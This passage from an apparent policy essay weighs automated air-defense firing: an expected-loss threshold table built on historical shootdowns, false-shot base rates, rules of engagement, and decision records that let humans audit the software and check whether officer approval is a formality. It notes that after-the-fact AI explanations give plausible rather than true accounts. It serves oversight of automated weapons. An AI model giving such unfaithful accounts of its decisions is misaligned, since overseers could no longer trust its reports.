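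The US military also makes poor use of the tests it already runs. According to Small Wars Journal's *Learning Under Fire at Home* (2026), dozens of counter-drone exercises have left data scattered among the services instead of allowing comparisons. Lopez reports that the Pentagon couldn't share with other agencies what it learned from real drone flights over its bases unless those agencies were pursuing a legal case.

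Supporters of automation can fairly reply that nobody tests human crews against unimagined raids either. People fail when surprised, and the Vincennes and Gettysburg crews failed even though they had time to spare. Engineers can correct a known software fault across a whole fleet, while retraining every crew takes much longer. The software should be compared with real, tired crews, and the Pentagon could do this by running it beside them for months, recording what it would have fired at without letting it fire. That would give good evidence of how the software handles ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle an enemy who waits until the automatic mode is on.

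### Does a missed missile cost more than a wrong shot?

If L is the loss when a missile gets through and W the loss from shooting at something harmless, firing does less harm on average when the probability that the track is a missile exceeds

W / (W + L)

The table counts only lives and assumes that every interceptor hits. It counts a missile that hits a ship as the number of deaths aboard the USS Stark, a fighter as its two crew members, and an airliner as the 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655. The figure for a nuclear warhead is invented.

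| Situation | Deaths if the missile gets through | Deaths from a wrong shot | Fire if the chance of a missile exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship in an empty ocean, only fighters nearby | 37 | 2 | 5% |
| The same ship beside an airline route | 37 | 290 | 89% |
| City that may face a nuclear cruise missile, with airliners nearby | 100,000 | 290 | 0.3% |

In the wartime ocean the premise holds by a wide margin, and an officer who waits for certainty is probably making a mistake. Next to an airline route, the answer reverses. If better armor cut the deaths from a hit to ten, the firing threshold in the ocean case would rise from 5 percent to 17 percent, and the crew could wait for a better track.

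The strongest case for delegation is in the last row, because even a very unlikely warhead seems worth shooting at. But comparing one missed missile with one wrong shot leaves out how many chances the software has to make each mistake. A homeland defense would watch thousands of harmless flights every day. If one such missile came every 50 years, then by the same arithmetic automatic fire would save lives overall even if it shot down 340 airliners in that time, or about seven a year. No government would accept that, and passengers would stop flying long before the 50 years were up.

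Nobody has proposed leaving automatic fire on over American cities year-round. In a crisis, an attack is much more likely, and the government can ground airliners, as it did on September 11, 2001. That would make the sky over a city more like the empty sky over the ocean. But clearing it takes hours, so it would not help against a surprise strike.

The rules for using force would have to change as well. Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape* contrasts police rules, which stress proportionality, with military rules written for massed attack under uncertainty. Switching from one to the other is a political decision that shouldn't be left to a software threshold, because the number of radar tracks doesn't establish that a country is at war.

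### Records of what the software decided

If commanders hand over some firing decisions to software, investigators will need to find out afterward why it fired. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* is mainly about software that allocates bandwidth, satellite images and weapons in a crisis, but its argument applies equally well to interceptors. Ordinary logs record what a system did but rarely the alternatives it considered. Asking another AI model to explain the choice later produces "a plausible account rather than a true one".

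The article instead calls for three records made at the time:

- what the system observed, and how confident it was in each observation
- the options available, and the score it gave each one
- the version of the model in use, because engineers keep adjusting thresholds and retraining models

One proposal is for the Pentagon to require in its contracts that the software record its confidence, and to name, before any crisis, a person who can order or override a decision and answer for it. The confidence record would help distinguish bad judgment from bad information. After the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, it could have shown whether the software gave the false missile track a high score or a marginal one.

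Records can't stop a wrong shot or give a crew more time. If a boost-phase interceptor hit another country's space rocket, records might help Washington persuade that country that it was an accident. But that would mean showing a rival how the defense chooses its targets, which the Pentagon would be very reluctant to do.

The same records could show how long each officer who approves shots had the track on her screen, what else she could see and whether she refused. Testers could plant false tracks in exercises and count how many the officers caught. If officers who approved in two seconds never refused a false track, the Pentagon would know that their approval was a formality.
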